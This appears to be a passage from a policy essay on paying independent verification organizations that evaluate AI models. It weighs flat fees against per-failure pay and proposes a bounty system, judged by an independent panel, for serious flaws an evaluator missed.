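Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would not pay independent verification organizations (IVOs) more for finding more failures. They also argue that IVOs shouldn't sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, because an evaluator that sells fixes would profit from finding more problems.

Their rule on payment is sensible because an IVO has to judge the whole system, including the parts that work. Suppose an IVO has three weeks left and would earn $50,000 for each failure it finds. It could run simple tests that reveal one minor failure a week, or spend all three weeks on a difficult question with a 20% chance of revealing a serious failure. The simple tests would earn it $150,000, and the difficult question $10,000 on average. A flat fee would pay the same for either, so the IVO could choose the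 one that mattered more.

Larger payments for serious failures would help, but they would give the IVO a reason to exaggerate. It might also count one weakness as several or test only where it expected the model to fail, so readers could no longer treat its failure rate as typical of the model. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem by rewarding readings that matched a re-check, whether they were high or low.

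Paying per failure works better when the tester only has to find a flaw that someone else can verify, and nobody relies on the tester for an overall judgement. For example, it is useful after an ordinary assessment, when the evaluator has run its planned tests and the developer wants people with different ideas to attack the model. An exaggerated claim does less harm at that stage because the developer can reject it without discarding the rest of the assessment.

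The administrator of a pooled fund could check an IVO's work by offering a $50,000 bounty to anyone who found a serious flaw that the IVO had missed within the scope of its assessment. Forty bounties would cost $2 million, a tenth of the $20 million reserve in the earlier example. The IVO couldn't claim them, since it might then hold back its best findings to collect the money later. An independent panel would judge the claims, because the developer might reject valid ones to avoid embarrassment and the IVO might do so to hide its mistakes.
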